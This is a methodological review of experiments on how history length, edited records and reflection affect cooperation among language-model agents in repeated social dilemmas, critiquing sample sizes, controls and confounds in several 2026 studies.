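One of the games was the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Public Goods Game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pot, which the software multiplies by 1.5 and shares equally. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant gains 2 extra points and the higher claimant loses 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. In the Trust Game, players get 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, and a player can get 20 by defecting on a cooperator.

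In the 18 pairings of model and game where cooperation fell with longer windows, the size of the drop varied widely. Between windows of 2 and 80, Mistral-7B lost only 3.0 percentage points in the Trust Game, while GPT-OSS-120B lost 85.4. Liu and colleagues describe cooperation in the other 10 pairings as staying at 95% or more, but only nine meet that threshold, and only at windows of 2 or more. The exception is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the Trust Game, where cooperation dipped to 90.2% with a window of 10.

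The table gives cooperation rates in percent for a few of the pairings.

| Model and game | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Mistral-7B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 81.7 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 93.6 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 42.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
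| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Public Goods Game | 8.2 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 63.1 | 53.0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 84.9% with a history window of 3 to 36.2% with a window of 5. Difficulty with long prompts is a poor explanation for this drop, since a window of 5 is only five short lines of text. In the Trust Game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated almost fully with a window of 5, and its cooperation fell only with longer windows. There seems to be no common window length below which cooperation stays high.

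Cooperation was usually much lower with a window of 0 than with a window of 1 or 2. This is expected in theory, because an agent without a record can't reciprocate, but the missing record probably wasn't the only cause. Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 2.7% of its Prisoner's Dilemma decisions with a window of 0, yet with a window of 1 it cooperated in all three runs from the first round, when its record was still empty. A sentence in the prompt gives the number of past rounds the agent can see, and this sentence or some other difference in the set-up may have changed the model's choice. Comparing windows of 0 and 1 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of remembering one round.

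The averages at long windows come from only three runs each, and the results sometimes differed completely between runs. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate in the Traveler's Dilemma with a window of 40 was 34.2%, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. One run near 100% and two near zero would give those numbers. The 500 rounds within each run add little information, because once a pair has settled into cooperating or defecting, later rounds mostly repeat the earlier ones.

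### The Prisoner's Dilemma results as a crossed design

Liu and colleagues tested every model with every window, so the crossed-design formula applies directly to their data. Here are the Prisoner's Dilemma results for windows of 2 and 80.

| Model | Window 2 | Window 80 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1% | 20.6% | −71.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.9% | 85.3% | −11.6 |
| Each of the other five | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0 |
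| Average of all seven | 98.4% | 86.6% | about −12 |

The overall mean is 92.5, and the memory effect is +5.9 for the short window and −5.9 for the long one. GPT-OSS-20B has a model effect of −36.1 and an interaction effect of +29.8 with the short window and −29.8 with the long one. Its short-window value is therefore 92.5 − 36.1 + 5.9 + 29.8 = 92.1. The average loss of about 12 points is close to Mistral-7B's loss only by coincidence, and it does not fit any of the other six models.

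The gap between GPT-OSS-20B and the five fully cooperative models grows from 7.9 to 79.4 points, and the gap between it and Mistral-7B from 4.8 to 64.7. Three runs per setting are enough to establish a change this large, especially since GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate was also below 25% with windows of 10, 20 and 40. A claim about how much less cooperative GPT-OSS-20B is than the other models therefore can't be interpreted unless it states the window size.

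The claim that GPT-OSS-20B is the least cooperative of the seven models in this game is more robust. It is true at every history window from 1 to 80, but not at 0, where GPT-OSS-20B cooperated more than four of the others.

The five models at 100% cooperation played against copies of themselves, so their records showed only mutual cooperation. An eighty-round window gave them eighty nearly identical lines and nothing new to react to. The experiment shows that these models don't start defecting in this game, but it can't show that they would keep cooperating after a long record of betrayal. Liu and colleagues call such pairings of model and game "memory immune", and they acknowledge that the immunity doesn't belong to the model alone. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, cooperated fully here but fell to 7.3% in the Trust Game.

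### Pairs and groups with unequal memories

To find out whether an agent in self-play defects because of its own long record or its partner's, Liu and colleagues had two copies of the same model play the Trust Game, one with a two-round window and the other with an eighty-round window. With the pairs that had equal windows, this covers all four combinations of an agent's own window and its partner's. The table shows the agent's own cooperation rate.

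| Model | Own 2, partner 2 | Own 2, partner 80 | Own 80, partner 2 | Own 80, partner 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 38.0% | 17.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 22.3% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.2% | 32.3% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 40.7% | 30.5% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.1% | 32.2% | 12.9% | 6.1% |

When both agents start with short windows, lengthening Gemma's own window lowers its cooperation by 33.5 points, while lengthening its partner's lowers it by 13.2. The other four models are also affected more by their own window than by their partner's. A long-memory partner lowers cooperation in four of the five models, but Mistral-7B cooperates slightly more when its partner has a long memory. So the collapse in self-play doesn't require two long-memory agents reinforcing each other. This is the study's strongest evidence that the window affects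 how a model plays, and not just what kind of partner it faces.

Results were less consistent in the three-player Public Goods Game. Liu and colleagues conclude that even one long-memory agent spreads distrust through a group. The results for Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B fit that conclusion. Cooperation in GPT-OSS-20B's groups fell from 47.4% when all three agents had short memories to 28.2% with one long-memory agent and 15.9% with two. But Llama-4-Scout-17B's groups cooperated more with one long-memory agent (88.7%) or two (90.1%) than with none (82.6%), and cooperation dropped to 45.8% when all three agents had long memories. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost fully in every mixture. For Gemma, the differences between the mixed groups and the all-short group are smaller than the spread between the all-short runs.

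The Public Goods figures also show how unstable three-run averages can be. Two sets of results cover what appears to be the same condition, in which all the GPT-OSS-20B agents in a group had eighty-round windows. The average is 5.2% in the main sweep (standard deviation 0.4) and 21.2% in the results for unequal memories (standard deviation 22.3).

### A hundred agents on a plane

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) found a large effect with much shorter histories in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*. They placed 100 agents, all run by Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a square plane whose opposite edges join up. At each of 500 steps, an agent chooses whether to cooperate or defect and where to move, then plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with everyone within a fixed radius. Closer neighbors bring larger gains and losses, so an agent can respond to a defector by defecting or by moving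 away.

Each agent remembers its most recent encounters with each opponent, from zero to three depending on the trial, and keeps these records after the opponent leaves. An agent in a crowd can therefore hold dozens of records even when the memory length is three. The prompt also gives each agent a personality, expressed as scores on the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism. Hishiki and colleagues ran ten trials per memory length with these personalities and three per length without them.

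| Remembered encounters per opponent | Cooperation rate, with personalities | Average number of neighbors, with personalities | Cooperation rate, without personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.899 | 17.6 | 0.962 |
| 1 | 0.260 | 3.75 | 0.834 |
| 2 | 0.139 | 2.65 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.078 | 2.48 | 0.509 |

With no memory, the agents gathered into a large, stable cluster of cooperators. With one remembered encounter, clusters formed, collapsed and formed again. With three, the agents scattered and defected almost all the time.

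Increasing memory from none to three encounters also reduced cooperation without personalities, but by 45 points rather than 82, so the size of the memory effect depends on another part of the prompt. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that agents with distrustful profiles defect early and that memory then causes defection to spread. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by removing only the distrustful profiles. In the three trials without personalities, Gemini 2.0 Flash still cooperated about half the time with the longest memory, which a report that it "stops cooperating when it remembers" would omit.

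The revised study reports results for only one model, so it can't show whether another would respond in the same way. The original version also included experiments with a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, but the revision omits them "pending further validation".

Hishiki and colleagues also used a program to score the emotional tone of sentences in which agents cited the past to explain their choices. The average score, on a scale from −1 to +1, fell from +0.60 with no memory to −0.24 with a memory of three encounters. When only the first 30 steps were counted, it fell from +0.49 to −0.09 between the same conditions, which they take as evidence that the model itself interprets longer histories more negatively. But 30 steps is enough time for many real defections, so the sentences may accurately describe a worse history. Giving the model identical records and varying only their length would separate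 the two explanations.

### A null result and its sample size

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) found no clear effect of memory. They tested agents on the Dining Philosophers problem, a classic computer science puzzle. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left forks at the same moment, nobody can eat, which is a deadlock. An episode also counts as a deadlock if the agents haven't finished their meals after 30 steps.

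With Gemini 2.5 Flash, all agents acting at once and no messages, 90% of episodes ended in deadlock.

| Condition | Runs | Deadlock rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 30 | 90% | 74.4% to 96.5% |
| Last 3 steps | 20 | 85% | 64.0% to 94.8% |
| Last 5 steps | 20 | 90% | 69.9% to 97.2% |
| Last 3 steps and one round of messages | 20 | 80% | 58.4% to 91.9% |

These intervals are wide enough to hide an effect that most people would care about. Suppose memory really reduced deadlocks from 90% to 70%. The usual formula for the number of runs needed in each condition, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect (its power), is

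n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. With p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.7 and p̄ = 0.8, this gives (1.109 + 0.460)² / 0.04, or about 62 runs per condition. By the same approximation, 30 runs without memory and 20 with it would detect such a fall only about 44% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detection, the true rate with memory would have to be as low as about 55%.

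The experiment was large enough to detect dramatic effects. Three rounds of messages before each action cut deadlocks from 90% to zero in 20 runs, and so did a paragraph that told agents which fork to pick up first. Memory evidently had no effect that large, but Hasan and BusiReddyGari write that they aren't claiming memory cannot help.

This result is consistent with the studies of social dilemmas because the prompt asks the philosophers to maximize the group's meals, so no agent gains by exploiting the others. A record of past moves mainly helps an agent predict who will reach for which fork, and identical agents could make the same predictions and collide again.

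### Why the results point in different directions

The studies may disagree partly because they define "no memory" differently. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an agent with a window of 0 knows nothing about its partner. In Hishiki and colleagues' experiments, an agent without memory still sees whether each neighbor is currently cooperating or defecting, which is roughly what a window of 1 would show. If the two conditions are equivalent, the studies mostly agree that cooperation is high when agents have a little information about their partners, and that more history then lowers it. The philosophers without memory also see which adjacent forks are taken. None of these studies tested this explanation, which would require hiding the current state as well as the past.

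The game clearly matters. Liu and colleagues ran the same models with the same windows in four games, and GPT-OSS-120B's opposite results in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game can't come from the model or the window alone. But the games differ in payoffs and stories, and one has a third player, so the comparison doesn't show which feature is responsible.

Whether a longer history raises or lowers cooperation may also depend on the partner. Llama 2 cooperated more with a long history when its opponent always defected, whereas the declines in the later studies come from agents that mostly faced copies of themselves. Cooperating with a constant defector was a mistake, but the loss of cooperation in the later studies lowered both players' payoffs. The cooperation rate alone therefore doesn't show whether more memory makes agents play worse. None of these studies tested one model with the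 same history windows against both a constant defector and a copy of itself.

Whether partners stay the same may also matter. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated play with other arrangements meant to support cooperation, and found that the cooperation repeated play produces "deteriorates drastically when co-players vary". Partners never changed in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, whereas the agents of Hishiki and colleagues moved around and met new neighbors. Neither study varied both memory length and partner turnover, so this explanation also remains untested.

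Liu and colleagues tested several explanations for the decline in cooperation. The decline also occurred in pairs where only one player had a long memory, so it doesn't depend on both players having one. In another experiment, they kept the prompt at eighty rounds but replaced most of the history with invented records of cooperation. Cooperation recovered, which counts against prompt length as the main cause.

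Another experiment removed the instruction to reason before acting. With a window of 80, cooperation was higher without the instruction in 17 of the 28 pairings, lower in 4 and unchanged in 7. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate in the Trust Game rose from 6.9% to 100%. But GPT-OSS-20B's rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma still fell from 96.8% to 25.3% as its window grew from 2 to 80, so written reasoning can't be the only reason that longer histories reduce cooperation. In the Public Goods Game, removing the instruction lowered Gemma's cooperation from 53.0% to zero.

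The results without reasoning look odd at a window of 3. Gemma's cooperation rate in the Public Goods Game was 79.2% there and 0% at every other window. Llama-3.3-70B's rate in the Trust Game was 60.9% there and 100% at every other window from 1 to 80. Both exceptions are close to the rates with reasoning at that window (71.0% and 50.8%), so some of the runs may have used the wrong prompt. The comparison at a window of 80 doesn't depend on those runs.

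Liu and colleagues also suggest that cooperation declines because long histories draw models away from thinking about the future. In about 378,000 pieces of reasoning, words about long-term benefit made up a larger share of the counted vocabulary in the pairings that kept cooperating (0.504, against 0.340 in the others, with a window of 80). As the window grew, words about cooperation became rarer, while words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common. To test for more than correlation, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B further on 1,751 forward-looking pieces of reasoning from the Public Goods Game. With a window of 80, its cooperation rate rose to between 95.9% and 100% in all four games. This shows that training can remove the decline, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. They selected examples by style rather than action, but 98% of the examples with this style ended in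 cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

Noise remains the least tested explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional stray defection sets off retaliation, which then stays visible for the length of the window, as in the worked example with one accident. All their models chose with some randomness, so such accidents could happen. Hishiki and colleagues had the software flip each agent's chosen action with a probability of 3%. Among 17.6 cooperative neighbors, at least one would then defect by accident in about 41% of steps, and a record of three encounters with each would contain at least one accident about 80% of the time. A longer memory would therefore contain more defections even if every agent meant to cooperate. Neither study varied the error rate. Flipping 3% of moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma would be a simple test of this explanation and would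 also show whether the five models that cooperated in every round keep doing so once their records contain a defection.

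## Experiments that change what the history says

When a shorter history window raises cooperation, the cause may be the shorter prompt or the removal of past betrayals from it. Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the number of lines in the history the same and replacing real events with invented ones.

Other edits delete only some of the evidence, or keep the events and change the wording. Researchers have tried all of these on agents in social dilemmas, though some controlled their experiments much more carefully than others.

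### Seventy-eight invented rounds

Liu and colleagues edited the game history shown to five models in the Trust Game. The prompt always listed eighty rounds. The most recent X rounds were real, and the older ones were invented rounds in which both players cooperated and earned 10 points each. X ranged from 2 to 78, with three runs of 500 rounds at each setting. The table compares the strongest edit with the unedited results for windows of 2 and 80.

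| Model | 2 real rounds | 78 invented rounds, then 2 real | 80 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 84.0% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 36.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 97.4% | 6.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0% | 87.9% | 2.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 45.4% | 34.8% |

The last two columns have prompts of equal length, yet cooperation differs by 10.6 to 90.5 points, so a long prompt is not enough to cause the collapse. From the first column to the second, the prompt grows by 78 lines and cooperation rises in all five models. But the added lines also contain favorable information about the partner, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Padding two real rounds with 78 lines of irrelevant text would isolate it, but Liu and colleagues did not try this.

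Under one rule from the worked example, "defect if the other player defected anywhere in the visible window", adding old cooperative rounds would change nothing, so that rule does not explain the rise above the two-round level. Under the other rule, "defect if the other player defected in more than half of the visible rounds", an agent would always cooperate when X is 40 or less, because at least half of the visible rounds are then cooperative. With X at 40, however, Gemma cooperated in only 10.6% of decisions and Llama-4-Scout-17B in 11.6%. The models seem to respond to the overall balance of the record while giving recent rounds more weight, though it is hard to be sure about the extra weight because the invented rounds always came first.

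Mistral-7B is an exception. It cooperated 38.3% of the time with 40 real rounds in its history, but only 28.5% of the time when 40 invented cooperative rounds came before them. Invented cooperation also lowered its rate when X was 5, 10 or 20, but raised the rates of the other four models at those settings.

The edited record describes a more cooperative partner, so the recovery does not prove that these models have a cooperative disposition that a long record of defections suppresses. A player who retaliates would defect against a partner who usually defects and cooperate with one who cooperated in 78 of the last 80 rounds, with the same disposition in both cases. The experiment separates the effect of the record's content from the effect of its length. It does not show how the model would act independently of its partner's behavior, and it is not clear that the model has any such independent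 tendency.

The invented lines also show the agent itself cooperating, so a model could be responding to its partner, staying consistent with its own apparent past, or continuing the pattern on the page. Changing only the partner's moves would help distinguish these explanations.

Both players in each pair also had edited records. If the edit makes one player cooperate more, the other experiences more cooperation in the real rounds and can cooperate more in return. Liu and colleagues describe the eighty-line record as what the model sees at every round. If that includes the opening rounds, the players began with a long cooperative past, when ordinary players would have had almost none. The 84.0% for Gemma therefore combines its response to the text with the effects of more cooperative play.

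### Two invented histories compared

In the Traveler's Dilemma, Liu and colleagues added a useful control, a second invented history that contained defections. The software drew the claims for each invented round at random from the distribution of claims that players had actually made. It then changed claims of 2 or 3 to 2, the least cooperative claim, and claims of 4 or 5 to 5, the most cooperative. These are the cooperation rates with 78 invented rounds and two real ones.

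| Model | Invented cooperation only | Invented mixture | 80 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.0% | 94.5% | 35.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 41.8% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.4% | 28.8% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-OSS-20B gives the cleanest result of all the edits. Its two invented histories were equally long and differed only in their events, yet cooperation differed by almost 39 points between them. With the mixture, the model behaved much as it did with its real record.

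Gemma's result is harder to explain. It cooperated almost fully even when the invented history included defections, so removing defections can't be the whole reason for its recovery. The recoding may have made the history friendlier than the original, since it turned claims of 4, which don't count as cooperation, into 5s. The recovery could also be due to chance. When Liu and colleagues replaced only two of the eighty rounds with cooperative ones, Gemma's average was 82.3%, compared with 35.3% for the unedited record. With five replaced rounds it was 62.2%, with a standard deviation of 52.6 points across three runs. Either a couple of invented rounds at the start can determine how Gemma plays the whole game, or three runs are too few to say much about Gemma here.

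### Same record, different reader

Two other experiments in the same study changed how the model processed the record but not the record itself. In one, Liu and colleagues told the models to output only an action, without reasoning first. For each of the seven models, they highlight the game in which this helped most at a window of 80, and those gains average 47.3 points. Across all 28 pairings of model and game, the average gain is 10.4 points.

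For the question of memory, it matters more whether a longer window still lowers cooperation when the models don't write out their reasoning. The table shows how much cooperation changed, averaged over the four games, when the window grew from 2 to 80 rounds.

| Models | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | −43.6 points | −43.3 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −59.3 points | −55.9 points |
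| Average of the other five | −17.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Average of all seven | −27.2 points | −14.9 points |

Removing the reasoning step roughly halved the average memory effect, but nearly all of that reduction came from five models. This is probably because OpenAI trained the two GPT-OSS models to reason before they answer, so an instruction not to explain may have hidden their reasoning without stopping it. If so, the experiment didn't test those models without reasoning.

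The small effect in the other five models doesn't necessarily mean that they became more forgiving. Without reasoning, Gemma cooperated in every decision in two of the games and almost never in the other two, whether it saw two rounds or eighty. An agent that acts the same way regardless of the record can't be harmed by a longer one, but it can't reciprocate either. The average for the five also includes one very unstable result, Llama-4-Scout-17B in the Traveler's Dilemma, where cooperation rose from 0.7% to 66.6% with a standard deviation of 46.9 points.

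Liu and colleagues also argue that cooperative models notice the defections in a long record and override them, since some of these models mention defection in up to about 90% of their reasoning. But mentioning defection is weak evidence that a model has seen any. One of their sample texts, from Llama-4-Scout-17B, discusses what might happen if a player undercut the other, although the model's record was eighty fully cooperative rounds with no defections to override.

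In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues changed the model's weights by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning from the Public Goods Game. The model gained between 14.7 and 79.3 points at a window of 80. To choose the training examples, they first searched for words about the future, then had Llama-3.3-70B score 12,000 of the results for forward-looking content, coherence and attention to the specific history. They kept only high-scoring examples and limited near-duplicates.

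The trained model also cooperated more at a window of 2, where there was much less decline to repair.

| Game | Gain at window 2 | Gain at window 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3.1 points | 14.7 points |
| Public Goods Game | 25.0 points | 49.6 points |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 45.8 points | 79.3 points |
| Trust Game | 54.3 points | 65.2 points |

On average, about three-fifths of the gain at eighty rounds was already present at two rounds. Training mostly made Mistral-7B more cooperative in general, and to a lesser extent protected it from the effect of long histories. The model can't simply have learned to write the label of the cooperative action, because that label was A0 in training and is A3 in the Traveler's Dilemma. It could still have learned to pick whichever action is cooperative.

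After training, the model played only against copies of itself, so a model that cooperated with everyone, even a partner who always defects, would have earned the same scores. Testing it against such a partner would be an easy check. Training on a second dataset that is just as cooperative but doesn't discuss the future would show whether the forward-looking style matters.

### Deleting evidence partway through a game

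*Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model resumes cooperating when it loses the evidence of its opponent's defections. Two models from OpenAI (GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini) and two from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash) each played 20 rounds against a program that always defects. After 14 rounds, the software either left the history alone, removed the records of the opponent's defections, kept only the last three rounds, or kept only the last seven.

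The researchers crossed these edits with two settings, memory (whether the prompt included the game history) and reflection, each turned on or off. Each of the 48 runs included all four edits, for a total of 192 games. The 3,840 "match records" they report are single decisions, and decisions within a game are far from independent.

Cooperation fell after the edit in every condition, and Monoli and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on "a consolidated behavioral state" that outlasts the evidence for it. But cooperation also fell in the control, which had no edit. The relevant number is therefore each condition's change minus the control's change, which the table gives in brackets. All figures are percentage points.

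| Edit after 14 rounds | All runs | Memory on | Memory off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | −5.36 | −10.02 | −0.69 |
| Remove the opponent's defections | −5.06 (+0.30) | −4.17 (+5.85) | −5.95 (−5.26) |
| Keep the last 3 rounds | −4.37 (+0.99) | −7.04 (+2.98) | −1.69 (−1.00) |
| Keep the last 7 rounds | −7.04 (−1.68) | −9.23 (+0.79) | −4.86 (−4.17) |

Across all runs, the edits made a difference of less than two points in either direction. Each figure in that column is the average of the two columns to its right, so the headline results include the runs with memory off. The prompt in those runs contained no history, so editing the history could have no effect. The differences of up to 5.26 points in those runs are a rough measure of noise.

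With memory on, cooperation fell less after each of the three edits than it did in the control. This is the opposite of the claim that erasing the defections "deepens the collapse of cooperation". The largest difference, 5.85 points, equals about eight of the 144 decisions that models with memory made after that edit, and is about the size of the noise. It's therefore unclear from this experiment whether deleting the defections restored a little cooperation or none.

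Even the fall in the control comes mostly from the opening round, which is included in the average for the first 14 rounds. Nearly all models with memory cooperated in that round, before they had seen a defection. Overall, these models cooperated in 16.8% of decisions before the edit and about 9.2% after it. Without the opening round, the earlier figure is only about 10.4%, so the edit had little decline to reverse.

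A larger experiment with the same design would still be a weak test of whether a model's state outlasts the evidence for it. The opponent had defected in every round, so a record of the last three or seven rounds showed the same pattern as the full one. Removing all the defections did change the pattern, but the opponent defected again in the next round. At the start of the game, a single defection had cut cooperation among models with memory from 100% to 4% or less. A model with no lasting state could therefore cooperate once after the edit and then return to defecting, which is also the best reply to this opponent.

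Some of the evidence also remained. When reflection was on, the software left the model's earlier reflections in the prompt, and these could include the claim that the opponent always defects. Monoli and colleagues recognize this, and elsewhere they call the models' retaliation "stateless" and attribute it to the text in the prompt. That explanation fits how language models work much better than a consolidated state does, because a fresh copy of the model, given the same edited prompt, would choose in the same way.

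They also report that cooperation fell by 8.26 points with reflection and 2.65 without, and they interpret the 5.61-point difference as reflection anchoring the models to their old behavior. But the difference was already 4.96 points in the control, which had no edit, so most of it can't be a failure to adapt to one.

The experiment also doesn't measure retaliation after the opening rounds. Monoli and colleagues report a 91.7% chance of defecting "after an observed opponent defection", but their calculation includes 650 cases that follow cooperation, and the opponent never cooperated. The condition must therefore be the model's own previous move, so the 91.7% is how often a model that defected in one round did so again in the next. Testing whether defection depends on the opponent's behavior requires an opponent that sometimes cooperates.

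Switching memory off altogether seems to have had a clearer effect, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the history. Before the edit, models cooperated in 34.4% of decisions without memory and 16.8% with it. Cooperation without memory stayed between about 25% and 42% in every round. In the first round, models with memory cooperated almost every time, even though neither group had any history yet. Something else in the prompt must have differed, as it probably did between windows of 0 and 1 in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

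### Telling the same events in different words

An edit can also change the format of the history while keeping the events the same. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gave models the same history of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in four formats, as a table or a series of sentences, with or without summary statistics such as each player's cooperation rate and total payoff. They tested four models released in 2025, with 30 runs per condition, many more than in the other editing experiments. The table below gives results for self-play, in percentage points of cooperation.

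| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table replaced by sentences | −6.2 | +0.2 | +9.0 | +0.5 |
| Statistics added to the table | −1.3 | +2.7 | +10.7 | +1.0 |
| Largest gap among the four formats | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| Largest gap among three persona formats | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |

The largest gap in cooperation between memory formats is statistically significant only for GPT-5.2. Gemini's gap is more than twice as large, but its runs varied too much to rule out chance. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was close to 98% in the baseline condition, and its runs varied so little that even a small difference was detectable.

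The persona is the part of the prompt that tells the model what kind of player to be. Ye and colleagues described a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit, and they wrote this persona as prose, a list or a table. Changing prose to a list cut GPT-5.2's cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%. The list also changed the wording slightly and put staying competitive on its own line. But the table used the same words as the list, and GPT-5.2's cooperation with it was only 1.2 points lower than with prose, so the wording doesn't seem to explain the drop.

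This comparison may understate how much the format of memory matters relative to the format of the persona. Ye and colleagues tested the memory formats only with the prose persona, under which GPT-5.2 almost always cooperated. Its history was then a short list of cooperative rounds, and few ways of wording such a list would make the model defect. With the list persona, the history would contain many defections, and its wording might matter more. Nobody has tested that combination, or whether the format of memory matters more in a history of eighty rounds than in one of nine.

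Self-play also changes how large an effect looks. Ye and colleagues repeated the persona experiment with four fixed opponents: tit-for-tat, a random player, a constant cooperator and a constant defector. Replacing prose with a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against the fixed opponents, ignoring direction, compared with 75.2 points in self-play. In self-play, each copy's first few choices enter the other's history, so a modest difference can grow.

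An edit's effect can also disappear when the partner changes. Replacing prose with a table changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 58.9 points against the fixed opponents but only 1.2 points in self-play. A researcher who looked only at self-play would have concluded that the table made no difference. Liu and colleagues tested their edits only in self-play, so the effects against other partners could be much smaller or larger.

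If the software in this experiment couldn't read a model's answer after one retry, it recorded a defection. A format that made answers harder to read would therefore have looked like one that made the model less cooperative. In any comparison of formats, researchers can rule out this problem by reporting how often unreadable answers were recorded as defections in each condition.

### A longer window in a simulated social network

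Ye and colleagues also varied memory length in a simulation of social media. A hundred agents, each with a fixed opinion about regulating AI, could post, repost, reply or stay silent over 15 rounds. The researchers measured stance assortativity, which is positive when agents interact with like-minded agents more than expected from the overall pattern of interactions. They compared memory windows of two and four rounds, again with 30 runs each.

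| Model | Change in assortativity with four rounds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −0.009 | −0.035 to 0.018 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.063 | 0.049 to 0.076 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.080 | 0.065 to 0.094 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.092 | 0.057 to 0.127 |

Two more rounds of memory made three of the simulated networks more divided by opinion and had no detectable effect on the fourth. GPT-5.2's interval doesn't overlap with any of the others, which is good evidence that the effect of memory depends on the model.

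The result concerns whom agents talk to, so it can't be applied to cooperation. Memory may not be the only cause, either. The agents' prompt has no separate section for history, only a feed of recent posts by neighbors, so the window seems to work by letting older posts into the feed. If so, a longer window also gives agents more posts to choose from, including more by neighbors who agree with them.

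### Controls for an editing experiment

So far, changing the recorded events has affected cooperation much more than changing how the record describes them. Replacing real rounds with invented cooperation raised cooperation by up to 90.5 points, while rewording the same events moved it by at most 13.8. The comparison is uneven, because the larger figure comes from rewriting 78 of 80 rounds in a game where cooperation had already collapsed, and the smaller one from short games where it mostly hadn't. An experiment that varied both events and wording in the same game would settle which has the larger effect. Deleting evidence had no detectable effect in one test, but most of the deletions left the record's overall meaning unchanged.

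Each control in the table tests a different explanation for a change in cooperation.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited games over the same rounds | Cooperation was already changing | Monoli and colleagues |
| A sham edit that can't affect the prompt | The change is noise | Monoli and colleagues, in effect, with memory off |
| Two invented histories of equal length | Any invented record has this effect | Liu and colleagues, in one game |
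| Irrelevant text of equal length | The prompt's length matters | Nobody |
| An edit to one player's record only | The players influence each other | Nobody |
| An edit to the partner's moves only | The model continues its own past moves | Nobody at equal length |
| Removal of the same facts from reflections and totals | The evidence survives elsewhere | Nobody |

Several of these controls become unnecessary if researchers study one decision at a time. They could take a recorded forty-round game, change one of the partner's defections to cooperation, and give the model each version a few hundred times. The length would stay the same, the partner couldn't react, and the noise would be small. Moving the change from round 39 to round 5 would show how quickly a defection loses its influence, which is close to what people mean when they ask whether a model forgives. Researchers would still need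 whole games to find out what the model's response leads to, preferably against a partner that starts to cooperate at some point.

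## Experiments that remove or replace reflection, summaries and notes

Removing reflections, notes or model-written summaries takes away some of the model's own work as well as information about the game, so the result is harder to interpret than when an experiment shortens the window or edits the history.

### The Generative Agents ablation

Park and colleagues interviewed their simulated characters about self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. The software answered each question four times, each time with access to different parts of what the character had stored. A crowdworker wrote a fifth answer after watching a replay of the character's life and reading its memories.

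One hundred people then ranked the five answers by believability, for one random question from each area. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into TrueSkill ratings, which resemble the Elo ratings used in chess but allow more than two competitors.

| What the character could use | Rating |
|---|---|
| Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Observations and plans | 26.88 |
| Observations only | 25.64 |
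| Nothing (a crowdworker wrote the answer) | 22.95 |
| None of the three | 21.21 |

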